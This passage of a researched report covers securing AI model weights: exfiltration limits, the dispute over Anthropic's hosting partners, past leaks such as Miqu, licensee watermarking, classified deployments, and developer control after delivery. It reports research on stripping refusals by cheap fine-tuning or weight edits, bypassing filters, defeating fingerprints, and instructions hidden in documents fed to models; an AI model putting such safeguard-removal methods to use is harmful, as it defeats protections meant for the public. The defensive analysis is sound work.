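The last column matters because a thief may not need the whole file. Models often still work well with 4 bits per weight instead of the common 16, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size. In some designs, only part of the network handles each token, and a thief might find even a portion of the weights useful. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the effective size is no more than a tenth of the actual size. With a limit of 10 megabits a second, the security team might have less than a day to notice the theft instead of nine days.

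*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that a limit on the amount of data leaving a data centre works against any method of attack, because if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than that. The limit doesn't stop a thief who walks out with a disk. It also has to leave room for the answers sent to customers, which makes it difficult to apply.

Even a limit of 1 megabit a second on outgoing data would leave room for plain text, though not for many images or large files. A site that generates 10,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends out roughly 0.3 megabits a second. But RAND suggests a much stricter limit for SL4, perhaps 5 percent of the size of the weights in a year. For a one-terabyte model, that allows an average of only about 400 tokens a second.

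Compression would help, because text shrinks much more than weights do. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also proposes that the most capable models answer only short questions from a weaker model, which then writes the full text for the user. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and compatible with normal service, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

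Limiting how fast data can leave each site gives less protection when there are more sites. If an attacker uses a flaw in shared software to enter 20 sites, each limited to sending out 10 megabits a second, the attacker can take a different twentieth of the weights from each. A one-terabyte file would take about 11 hours to steal this way, and a 100-gigabyte file just over an hour. To prevent this, someone would have to monitor outgoing data across all the sites, which is difficult if they belong to different companies.

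The limit also depends on whoever controls the network to enforce it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) names Anthropic as a company that uses such limits, but AWS runs Bedrock's infrastructure, so AWS would have to apply them there. A customer that hosts the model on its own premises could get around the limit by connecting another cable or removing the disks, so in that case the limit only protects against theft by outsiders.

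### The dispute over Anthropic's hosts

In 2024 RAND noted that AI companies' voluntary safety policies had not yet defined concrete plans for security. A detailed public argument later arose over whether the security promises in Anthropic's policy also cover the organizations that host its models.

Anthropic calls its sets of protections AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It first used ASL-3 for a public model in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). At the time, Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

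Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (14 May 2025 version) set the goal of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope included criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees. The policy excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who have lasting access, or "can request time-limited access", to systems that process the weights. The policy also required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment".

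Anthropic announced in November 2025 that Microsoft would also host Claude. Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued at the time that Anthropic was probably breaking this policy. The policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams, which Amazon, Google and Microsoft could all have. Claude's weights were in many of these companies' data centres. A senior executive could give a team almost unlimited physical access to the machines, for example by having someone alter the access logs or redirect a new copy to a different server. Habryka thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty.

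Habryka inferred the number of data centres from the number of cloud regions that offered Claude. That estimate may be too high, since a cloud company can accept a request in one region and run the model in another. But the argument needs only one suitable data centre.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that ASL-3 protections applied everywhere Anthropic deployed its models, including partners' clouds, and that the company had made no exceptions. He declined to discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders dealt with the objection.

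Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said that Habryka's scenario was outside the policy's scope. He defined an insider as anyone with authorised access to the weights, at Anthropic or a partner, and said most of these people worked at Anthropic. Habryka had understood "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff, perhaps 50 to 100 people with the relevant access, and estimated that the broader definition covered 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky also doubted that cloud companies had teams dedicated to stealing from partners. Given what the models could do at the time, he worried mainly about individuals and small groups of terrorists.

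Karnofsky's definition is reasonable, but the policy refers to access to the systems, not permission to see the weights. Karnofsky admitted not knowing why Anthropic chose that wording. The definition also creates a problem for Anthropic's defence, because if a cloud executive has no authorised access to the weights, the exclusion doesn't apply, and the policy did commit Anthropic to protecting against that executive's espionage team. Karnofsky accepted that partners' employees with only physical access were in scope, and believed that Anthropic was well protected against them, but had not followed all the details of how it checked its partners' security.

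Participants disagreed about whether such a team could succeed. Habryka cited the paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic on confidential computing as a sign that ordinary data centres lacked the necessary protection. Another participant pointed out that the independent review of AWS's Nitro system had found no way for AWS employees to access customers' data. Habryka answered that this didn't rule out attacks by people with unlimited access to the hardware. By then, researchers had built cheap devices that defeat the protections of Intel and AMD servers. This supports Habryka's general point, but the researchers did not test the machines that run Claude. Anthropic has kept its arrangements with partners confidential, so outsiders can't tell who was right.

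Habryka estimated a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would think an attempted theft worth the risk within a year. One critic replied that the culprits would face prison and that a company like Microsoft would lose far more if caught than it could gain. Habryka pointed out that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests despite similar risks.

### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The version that took effect on 8 July 2026 no longer lists the attackers it covers and has no clause on partners' environments. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections but may change the specific measures.

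Anthropic also gives two reasons in the policy for excluding more insiders in 2025. First, it was worried that large numbers of people would use a model without safeguards to make weapons, and it thought a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. Second, it said few employees were capable of stealing the weights. The second reason weakens as Anthropic adds hosts, because each host brings more people who might be able to steal them.

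For more dangerous models, such as those that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological weapons, the policy recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. For models that can automate AI research, the recommendations don't require companies to treat each other as threats if they are bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Under such a regime, Anthropic might not have to protect its weights against Google, which is both a host and a competitor.

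Some oversight of partners remains. A designated executive reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a risk report that describes its security measures, though it may remove sensitive details about the organisations it works with.

Anthropic's public list of planned controls, which dates from 2024, includes temporary access to weights with a colleague's approval, close monitoring of that access, and fake weights that trigger an alarm when someone opens them (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic can apply all of these controls on machines it operates, but on Bedrock it has to rely on AWS to apply them.

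## What past leaks show and how copies are traced

Only one of the three best-known leaks of model weights began with a private licence. In another, someone stole the weights from the developer's systems, and in the third, they leaked from a free programme for researchers.

### Three leaks

NovelAI, run by Anlatan, sells subscriptions to models that write stories and draw anime-style pictures. It had not licensed its weights to anyone when an intruder broke into its code repositories in early October 2022. Its image models and source code soon circulated online.

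Anlatan responded with takedown notices, which ask a website to remove material that infringes copyright. In November it complained to Google about leaked model files, according to a notice quoted in a Hugging Face discussion of the image model Anything V3.0. Hugging Face's *takedown-notices* lists another complaint dated 22 November to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. GitHub (2022) published a third notice, about a user whom Anlatan had already caught once distributing its model and code. That notice also named 23 forks, which are other users' copies of the repository. NovelAI later published the weights of its oldest anime model itself, for research and personal use.

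According to *Runaway LLaMA*, on 24 February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models, which had 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied and accepted a noncommercial licence. CyberScoop reported that Meta approved applicants case by case. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent download link on the anonymous message board 4chan. BitTorrent downloaders pass pieces of a file to each other, so no single website held the only copy. Al-Sibai, in *Facebook's Powerful ChatGPT Competitor Leaks on 4Chan*, concluded that the leaker was most likely someone with early access, but nobody has publicly proved who it was.

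Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies, but the torrents kept working. In July 2023 it released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download. The researchers licensed to use LLaMA paid nothing, but like holders of the loosest private licences, they had readable weights and a contract that restricted how they could use them. They also far outnumbered the licensees a commercial developer would normally have.

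The privately licensed model that leaked was Mistral's. It appeared on 4chan and Hugging Face in late January 2024 under the name "Miqu". The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that it equalled or beat Mistral's best open model in most users' tests. Within days Mistral's head, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quoted Mensch as saying that the leaked copy was a compressed and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had built on Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few customers.

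Mensch suggested on Hugging Face that the uploader credit Mistral. The company didn't demand that the site remove the file, and the model remained available. Mistral could be relaxed about the leak because it already had better models. A developer that lost its newest model this way would have much more at stake.

### Since Miqu

No later leak of a privately licensed model's weights seems to have become widely known by late 2026, although AI companies have lost other secrets. In spring 2026, Anthropic accidentally released the source code of its coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic said that someone had made a packaging mistake and that no model weights were exposed, according to Security Point Break (2026). In May, hackers called TeamPCP stole 450 repositories of source code and training data from Mistral, according to the OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026).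 Mistral confirmed a breach but said its core systems were unaffected, and the OECD's summary doesn't mention weights.

The lack of reports is fairly good evidence that nobody has posted a leading private model on a public site, because thousands of people would download and test such a file, as they did with Miqu. It is much weaker evidence that nobody has stolen one secretly. An intelligence agency or competitor would have good reason to keep a stolen model to itself, a licensee that discovered the theft might tell only the developer, and some thefts go unnoticed.

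The lack of other reported leaks doesn't prove that private licensing is safe, because developers have handed over few of their best models in readable form, leaving few opportunities for a leak like Miqu. Powerful open-weight models also give a would-be leaker less reason to take the risk.

### A different mark in each copy

If every licensee receives an identical file, the developer can't tell from a leaked copy who leaked it. The developer needs to mark each copy with slight differences and record who received which one. If the leaker posts the file unchanged, the developer can compare it with those records. But compression or further training changes the numbers throughout the file, so the mark has to survive those changes, as it would have needed to with Miqu, which was already compressed when it appeared.

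*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) describes a method for models that contain many small networks, called experts. A router in the model chooses a few experts for each token. The method makes the router choose a particular expert when the prompt starts with a secret phrase, such as a made-up word that ordinary users would never type.

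Each licensee gets a 16-position code, with one of four symbols in each position. The developer trains 64 small sets of changes to the weights, one for each symbol at each position. To make a licensee's copy, it adds the 16 sets that match the licensee's code. Later, the developer can enter 16 secret phrases and see which expert the router picks after each one.

Sixteen positions with four symbols allow 4^16, or about 4.3 billion, different codes. Training the 64 sets took 1.3 hours on one graphics processor for the smallest model tested. Making a marked copy of that model then took less than a second on a desktop computer, so the computing time needed for marking wouldn't stop a developer from giving every licensee its own copy.

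The developer can also read the code by comparing weights. It subtracts the original weights from those of the suspect copy and estimates how much of each of the 64 sets is in the difference. In an untouched copy, the 16 sets that belong to the licensee's code score almost exactly 1, and the others almost exactly 0.

A thief can try to defeat this comparison by rewriting the weights without changing the model's behaviour. For example, if the model multiplies its input by one matrix and then another, the thief can multiply the first by a third matrix and the second by that third matrix's inverse. This changes both matrices but not their product. Liu and colleagues used such unchanged products to line up the two models before comparing them, and recovered the full code after common rewrites of this kind.

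If the suspect model is available only as an online service, the developer can't see its weights or router, but can still send it the secret phrases and compare its answers with those of candidate copies carrying different codes. This took 128 queries per copy when the service returned only text.

### How well the mark survives

Liu and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 31 billion parameters, from Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and the research institute AllenAI. They made 50 marked copies of each model and read every position in the code correctly, both from the router and from the weights. They also simulated up to 10,000 licensees and identified all of them. They recovered the complete code from the text of answers alone in 234 of 240 trials.

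The table shows how many positions they could still read after altering the copies.

| Change to the copy | Reading the router | Comparing weights | Using only answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | At least 98.8% |
| Compressing the marked weights to 4 bits | Little or no loss | 100% | At least 84% |
| Removing the least-used 25% of experts in the marked layers | 69–77% | 100% | At least 71% |
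| Removing the least-used 50% | 33–59% | 100% | At least 71% |

Removing experts weakens the router test because some of the experts that carry the code are gone. The mark's changes are in a different part of the model, so they are still there when the developer compares weights. With a quarter of the experts removed, the router test still picked the right licensee out of 10,000 for at least 90 percent of copies, because most codes differ in many positions. With half removed, the figure fell to between 12 and 73 percent.

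Fine-tuning barely affected the mark, but the test was mild. The researchers trained on 600 examples, two at a time for 300 steps. They also assumed that the thief had limited computing power, which may not be true of a large company or a government.

Several licensees could also average the weights of their copies to weaken the marks. If two of five colluders have the same symbol at a position, the set of changes for that symbol scores about 0.4 instead of 1. The developer can then look for a group of licensees whose codes would produce the observed scores. With 1,000 licensees, the standard 16-position code was enough to identify every member of groups of up to eight. With 10,000 licensees, the limit was five, because more combinations of licensees could explain the same scores. Longer codes did better. More skilled colluders could compare their copies, find the weights that differ and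 alter those.

There is little evidence on how often the answer-based test gives false positives. It never flagged an unmarked model as marked, but the researchers tried it on only the five original models. A method that wrongly flagged one unmarked model in four would still have about a 24 percent chance of flagging none of the five. Before using the method to accuse a customer, a developer would want to run it on many unrelated models and on models that other companies had fine-tuned.

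The mark also slightly reduces quality. The marked copies kept an average of 96.9 percent of the original models' accuracy across four benchmarks, but DeepSeek's model fell from 45.7 to 38.3 percent on reading comprehension. The method also works only on models with experts and a router, which LLaMA didn't have.

### Fingerprints in the model's answers

An older approach, which also works on other kinds of model, is to train a model to give a particular answer to a secret prompt. Researchers usually call this a fingerprint and use it to prove that a developer owns a model. A developer could also identify licensees by training a different prompt and answer into each copy, but each copy would then need its own training run. Some newer methods, such as the one in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), try to avoid this by generating the weight changes directly.

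The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning as historically the main test of whether a fingerprint lasts. The results vary widely. In *DNF* (2026), after two rounds of fine-tuning on 5,000 examples each, fingerprints from HashChain, which uses natural-looking prompts, no longer worked at all, while those from IF, which uses rare tokens, still worked every time.

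But *KinGuard* (2026) found that a version of IF was unreliable after fine-tuning on up to 52,000 examples, and that merging the model with another quickly erased the fingerprint. The two papers may disagree because they used different models and training data. Papers in this field often report almost perfect results for their own new methods, and *KinGuard* does too, so developers should test a fingerprint on their own models before relying on it.

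Merging a marked model with an unmarked one is a particular problem because it dilutes the changes that make up the fingerprint. *FPEdit* (2025) presents a fingerprint that compression hardly affected but that survived less often as the unmarked model's share of the mixture grew. One rival method worked at every proportion tested, probably because it relies on tokens that rarely appeared in the unmarked model's training data, so that model's weights had little effect on how the merged model responded to them.

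A thief who knows how fingerprints work is harder to trace than one who only fine-tunes or merges the model. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten recent fingerprinting schemes and bypassed all of them without making the models much less useful.

Developers can also compare the weights of models that carry no deliberate mark. Two models trained separately start from different random numbers and end up with very different weights, so a close match strongly suggests that one came from the other. A match can show that a leaked model is Mistral's, but not which customer had that copy.

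### What the developer gains from a trace

Suppose a copy with the code of Alder Vale, the invented hospital group, appears online. The developer knows that the copy came from one of six servers, or from the backup, and that someone defeated the encryption. It can stop supplying Alder Vale, investigate, and sue if the hospital group broke its contract. It can also leave its other licensees alone, when without a mark it would have to suspect them all.

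The mark doesn't identify the person who took the weights. It could have been an administrator, a visiting technician or a hacker. Alder Vale could also argue that the leak came from the developer, which could make another copy with the same code. The developer would have a stronger case if it had deposited its list of codes with a third party before delivery and kept records of every marked copy its staff made.

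A licensee that expects the developer to trace a leak has a reason to guard its copy well and watch its staff. The prospect of being traced deters a company, which has a reputation and money to lose, more than it deters an employee who hopes to stay anonymous within the company. It hardly deters an outside hacker, since the trace leads to the licensee that was hacked. For tracing to deter leaks, licensees also have to know that their copies are marked. Mensch mentioned Miqu's watermark only after the leak and didn't say whether Mistral had used it to find the customer.

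Tracing a leak doesn't recover copies already downloaded, and takedown notices work only on websites that cooperate. After the Claude Code leak, Anthropic had more than 8,000 copies and adaptations removed from GitHub. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* reported that a programmer had already used AI to rewrite the code in other languages, and that version stayed online. People can similarly fine-tune or merge leaked weights and publish the result under a new name. If the weights spread widely enough, the developer may also lose trade secret protection.

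To trace a copy, the developer also needs to examine it or at least query a service that runs it. If a thief runs the model privately and never shares it, the developer has nothing to test.

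## How models reach classified and air-gapped government networks

A government can't use a developer's ordinary online service on classified networks, because they are separate from the public internet. Someone has to bring the model inside, and only people with security clearances can work on it there. The best-documented examples are American.

The US Defense Department assigns cloud environments an Impact Level (IL) based on how sensitive their data is. IL5 is the highest level for unclassified data, and IL6 covers secret data. IL7 covers the most highly classified systems, though Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls the term "semi-official".

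### From the developer to a cleared user

Developers often prepare a special version of a model for the government. Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models in June 2025 and said they refuse less often when users give them classified material. The Pentagon asked OpenAI in a document for a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI says the document was a draft it rejected. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), OpenAI said it was unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" for national security work.

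Officials then have to authorise the environment where the model will run, including the machines, the network and the serving software. A developer can save time by putting its model in a cloud that already has this authorisation.

Staff can move the files across the network boundary on a drive or through a one-way link. They scan the files for malicious software and compare their digital fingerprint with the developer's to confirm that nothing has changed. The file format matters because some older formats can contain program code that runs when someone loads the model. Scanning can't show whether the weights will make the model behave badly, so the agency also has to test the model's answers.

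Once the model is running, cleared staff from the agency, a contractor or the developer operate it. If it fails on a classified document, they can't send that document to the developer's uncleared engineers. They have to reproduce the fault with unclassified text or find a cleared engineer. Every update goes through the transfer and at least some of the tests again.

### OpenAI's o3 on Venado

On 30 January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons design laboratory in New Mexico, announced that it would install OpenAI's o-series models, which reason through a problem before answering, on its Venado supercomputer (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Venado would then move to a classified network and serve researchers from Los Alamos and two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

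The weights reportedly arrived in May. Joshua Keating wrote in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that an OpenAI representative brought them in locked metal briefcases, with armed security. Keating visited the laboratory in January 2026 and interviewed several officials, but doesn't say who described the delivery. Neither the laboratory's announcements nor OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) mentions the briefcases. The story is plausible, since even a very large model fits on a few drives, but there is no public first-hand account of it.

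Keating says Venado was not yet on the classified network when the weights arrived, and that researchers first used the model for a wide range of science. The laboratory then moved the whole machine to the classified network with the model already installed, so the courier didn't have to carry the weights across the classification boundary. Keating describes the laboratory's computers as cut off from the wider internet, which may be why someone had to bring the files in person. OpenAI also had reason not to send them over a network, where a thief might intercept them.

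On 28 August, seven months after the agreement, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3 on the classified network. The laboratory planned to use the machine to study safeguards against biological threats and the ageing of plutonium, among other subjects. OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-5, to the public three weeks earlier.

The move cut off several unclassified research projects that were using Venado. According to Vox, this was one big reason the laboratory planned two more supercomputers for 2026, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive science.

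The Venado agreement put the weights on the government's own machine, so the laboratory has custody of them. OpenAI's later Pentagon agreement, by contrast, allows only cloud deployment. It is unclear from the announcements who operates the serving software at the laboratory, what Microsoft contributed, or whether the laboratory's administrators can read the weights. OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security and advice from its researchers with security clearances. That gives OpenAI a say in what the laboratory uses the model for, but doesn't necessarily let it see any prompts.

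### Claude through Palantir and AWS

Claude reached classified networks through a partner's cloud. In November 2024, Anthropic, AWS and Palantir, which supplies data-analysis software to the military, announced that US defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude. The model ran within Palantir's software in an AWS-hosted environment that already had IL6 authorisation, so Anthropic didn't need to build a classified data centre or install a copy at each agency.

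This gave Anthropic a long head start. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* reported that only Anthropic's models were part of the department's classified work at the time. Military staff used Claude in Palantir's Maven Smart System, which sorts and analyses intelligence.

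Claude was hard to remove from the Pentagon because it was built into several systems. In February 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on military use, and an appeals court upheld the decision in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said on 10 September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched months earlier. The Pentagon stopped using Claude by early October, as 정 (2026) reported in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, citing the BBC. It had aimed to finish by the end of August.

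Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. He worried about what would have happened if that model "hadn't kept up with the frontier" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### The agreements of May 2026

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its IL6 and IL7 networks. The companies are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Michael distinguished among developers of proprietary models, suppliers of open-source models, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and AWS.

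The announcement gave the companies permission to deploy, but it didn't confirm that their models were running. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were already on contract and others were still finalising details. The Pentagon didn't say when the models would be available. DefenseScoop could not find out whether all eight had full authorisation for classified networks.

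Reports over the next few weeks were hard to reconcile. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) said the department had already deployed tools from OpenAI and SpaceX. In June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems. Both may be right if the department used the models for some tasks while testing them for others. Michael's remarks in September are better evidence because they described Maven users comparing newer versions of ChatGPT with xAI's Grok. He said the users liked ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both, but he gave no figures and had an obvious interest in praising the replacements.

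| Model or supplier | Permission | Evidence of classified use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos | Agreement in January 2025 | Running on a classified network by August 2025, according to the laboratory |
| Claude at the Pentagon | Through Palantir's authorised environment | In use in Maven, but withdrawn by October 2026 |
| ChatGPT at the Pentagon | Agreements in February and May 2026 | In use in Maven by September 2026, according to Michael |
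| Grok at the Pentagon | Agreements in February and May 2026 | In use in Maven by September 2026, according to Michael |
| Gemini at the Pentagon | Agreement in May 2026 | Reported tests in June 2026 |
| Reflection | Agreement in May 2026 | None; it had not publicly released a model by July 2026, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren |

There is less evidence from other governments. For example, when Singapore's Home Team agency became an early Gemini customer, it described only what it expected to do.

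### What "lawful operational use" covers

The Pentagon said the eight companies had agreed to deployment "for lawful operational use". Taken at face value, the phrase allows any legal use. The department listed warfighting, intelligence and routine office work as the intended areas.

The phrase therefore matters most where the law sets few limits. Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. The department also buys large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data. A Pentagon directive does require autonomous weapons to leave commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department can change its own directives. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon adviser, was more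 positive, saying that the wording acknowledged public anxiety about military AI and calling the wider choice of models "long overdue".

Individual contracts may be stricter than the announcement. When OpenAI agreed in February to deploy its models on the classified network, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected the company's principles. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reported that these principles prohibit domestic mass surveillance and require human responsibility for the use of force. Warren asked whether the May agreement kept that language.

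In her letter of 6 July, Warren asked for the full terms of all eight agreements and an explanation of any differences between them. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered other companies terms that it refused Anthropic, how it tests competing models for a particular task, and why it chose Reflection. She set a deadline of 20 July and complained that the Pentagon had given no details in response to earlier requests from Congress. None of her ten questions is directly about who holds the weights or how quickly the models receive updates, though the full contracts might show this.

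A lawsuit made some documents public in September. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, on the July 2025 contracts and their later amendments. The only contract in the set that reflects a deployment on a classified network is OpenAI's. The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies.

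### How long approval takes

The Pentagon hasn't published a typical approval time for IL6 or IL7. The clearest comparison is GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work. When the Pentagon launched the platform with Gemini in December 2025, officials said that ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. In June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to arrive in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). ChatGPT and Grok both went live on 31 August after clearing IL5 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

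That was almost nine months after the original promise, though negotiations may explain some of the delay. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) mentioned "months of security testing". For classified use, about six months passed between OpenAI's February agreement and Michael's account of ChatGPT in Maven, but Maven may have switched well before he spoke.

### Old models and late repairs

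Suppose an agency needs six months to approve a model and starts reviewing the next one only after installing the last. Even if it always picks the newest version, that version is six months old on its first day of use and a year old when its replacement arrives. If the agency started a new review every three months, its model would be between six and nine months old, but it would need enough cleared testers to run two reviews at once. Using several developers' models, as the Pentagon now does, adds to the testing.

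Such a delay leaves known faults in place as well as old models. If someone discovers a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, a developer can add a filter to its own service the same day. On an isolated network, the old safeguards stay until staff carry in the new filter, test it and install it. Flaws in the serving software last longer for the same reason.

Isolation makes some of these faults harder to exploit, because an outsider can't send prompts to the model. But a cleared employee can, and an adversary could hide instructions in one of the outside documents that analysts give the model. The agency can reduce the delay by approving filters and serving software separately from the weights, so that it doesn't have to repeat every test for a small repair.

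A newer model wouldn't solve every problem for users. One US official told Vincent that they could get as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed the difference on features that GenAI.mil lacked. It had no API access, didn't allow the official to build agents, and couldn't work inside an email inbox. This was one person's estimate about an unclassified platform. On an air-gapped network, developers would have to deliver and update those features as well as the weights.

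## What a developer can still see, change or stop after delivery

After handing over a model, a developer can see, change or stop only what the arrangement allows. The refusals a model learned in training come with its weights, but filters, logs and account checks work only if someone at the new site runs them.

### What travels with the weights

The weights include the model's trained refusals and its other tendencies, such as its caution and typical mistakes. They don't come with updates, account bans or a way for the developer to recall the model.

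Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security users, is a well-documented example. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from one of Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Pentagon, describes three layers of protection on commercial Claude. Anthropic trains the model to behave well, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires users to accept a usage policy.

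On Claude Gov, the middle layer is much weaker. A monitor gives prompts a risk score, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The usage policy still applies, but only as a contract, because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it.

The table compares this with the other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Trained refusals | Filters around the model | Who can see prompts | Who installs updates | How the developer can stop the model |
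|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service the developer runs | Remain | Developer runs them | Developer | Developer | Switch it off |
| Partner cloud such as Bedrock | Remain, unless fine-tuning weakens them | Host runs them | Host | Host | Ask the host |
| Sealed server that contacts the developer | Remain | Developer can build them into the approved software | Customer | Developer | Withhold keys |
| Air-gapped government copy | Remain, unless the agency can alter the weights | Agency runs those it has accepted | Agency | Agency's or supplier's cleared staff | Let the licence expire, if the software enforces an end date |
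| Readable copy under licence | Remain until the licensee removes them | Licensee decides | Licensee | Licensee decides | Go to court |

A developer can't ban individual accounts it can't see. If a hospital group runs the model on a sealed server, for example, the developer can cut off the whole group but not the one employee who is misusing the model.

Recall works best when the developer or a cooperative host runs the machines. In June 2026, US officials ordered Anthropic to limit foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended both models (DiMolfetta 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*). If a customer had held a readable copy of the weights in its own building, Anthropic could only have asked that customer to stop using it.

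### When the licensee changes the copy

Fine-tuning can cheaply undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues spent less than 20 cents fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, and the model then complied with many requests it would normally have refused. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken refusals. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its discharge letters might therefore accidentally make it less safe.

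Qi's team used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where OpenAI can screen the training data and test the result. A host such as AWS can do the same for models it fine-tunes on a customer's behalf. No outside party can run these checks when a licensee trains readable weights on its own machines. The licensee may not even need training to remove a model's refusals. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that a simple edit to the weights removed most refusals from 13 open chat models and left their other abilities largely intact.

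Removing a filter is easier still, because it is a separate program. Whoever operates the model can stop sending text through the filter, and the model will work as before. A sealed server can prevent this if the developer includes the filter in the software that attestation checks, because a server without the filter then gets no key. This works only as long as the hardware protection holds.

Without such a design, trained refusals restrain a licensee's employees better than they restrain the licensee itself. An employee who makes a forbidden request gets a refusal, but an organisation that holds readable weights can change them so that the model stops refusing.

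### What Anthropic could do to Claude at the Pentagon

Anthropic's terms for military use forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing laws were not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

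According to the Northern District of California, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to accept. He said that otherwise he would declare the company a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and in early March the Pentagon excluded it under two laws. Anthropic filed two suits on the same day, one of them in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because only that court can review exclusions under one of the laws.

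In a memo explaining the exclusion, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also feared hidden biases, backdoors and "drift", meaning that the model might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

Anthropic answered in sworn declarations that it only supplies the model, either to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. It said that after delivery it cannot access, alter or shut down the copy, or see the Pentagon's prompts. A deployed model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can't patch it the way a software company patches a program. It has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before approving it, and Anthropic doesn't conduct or supervise those tests.

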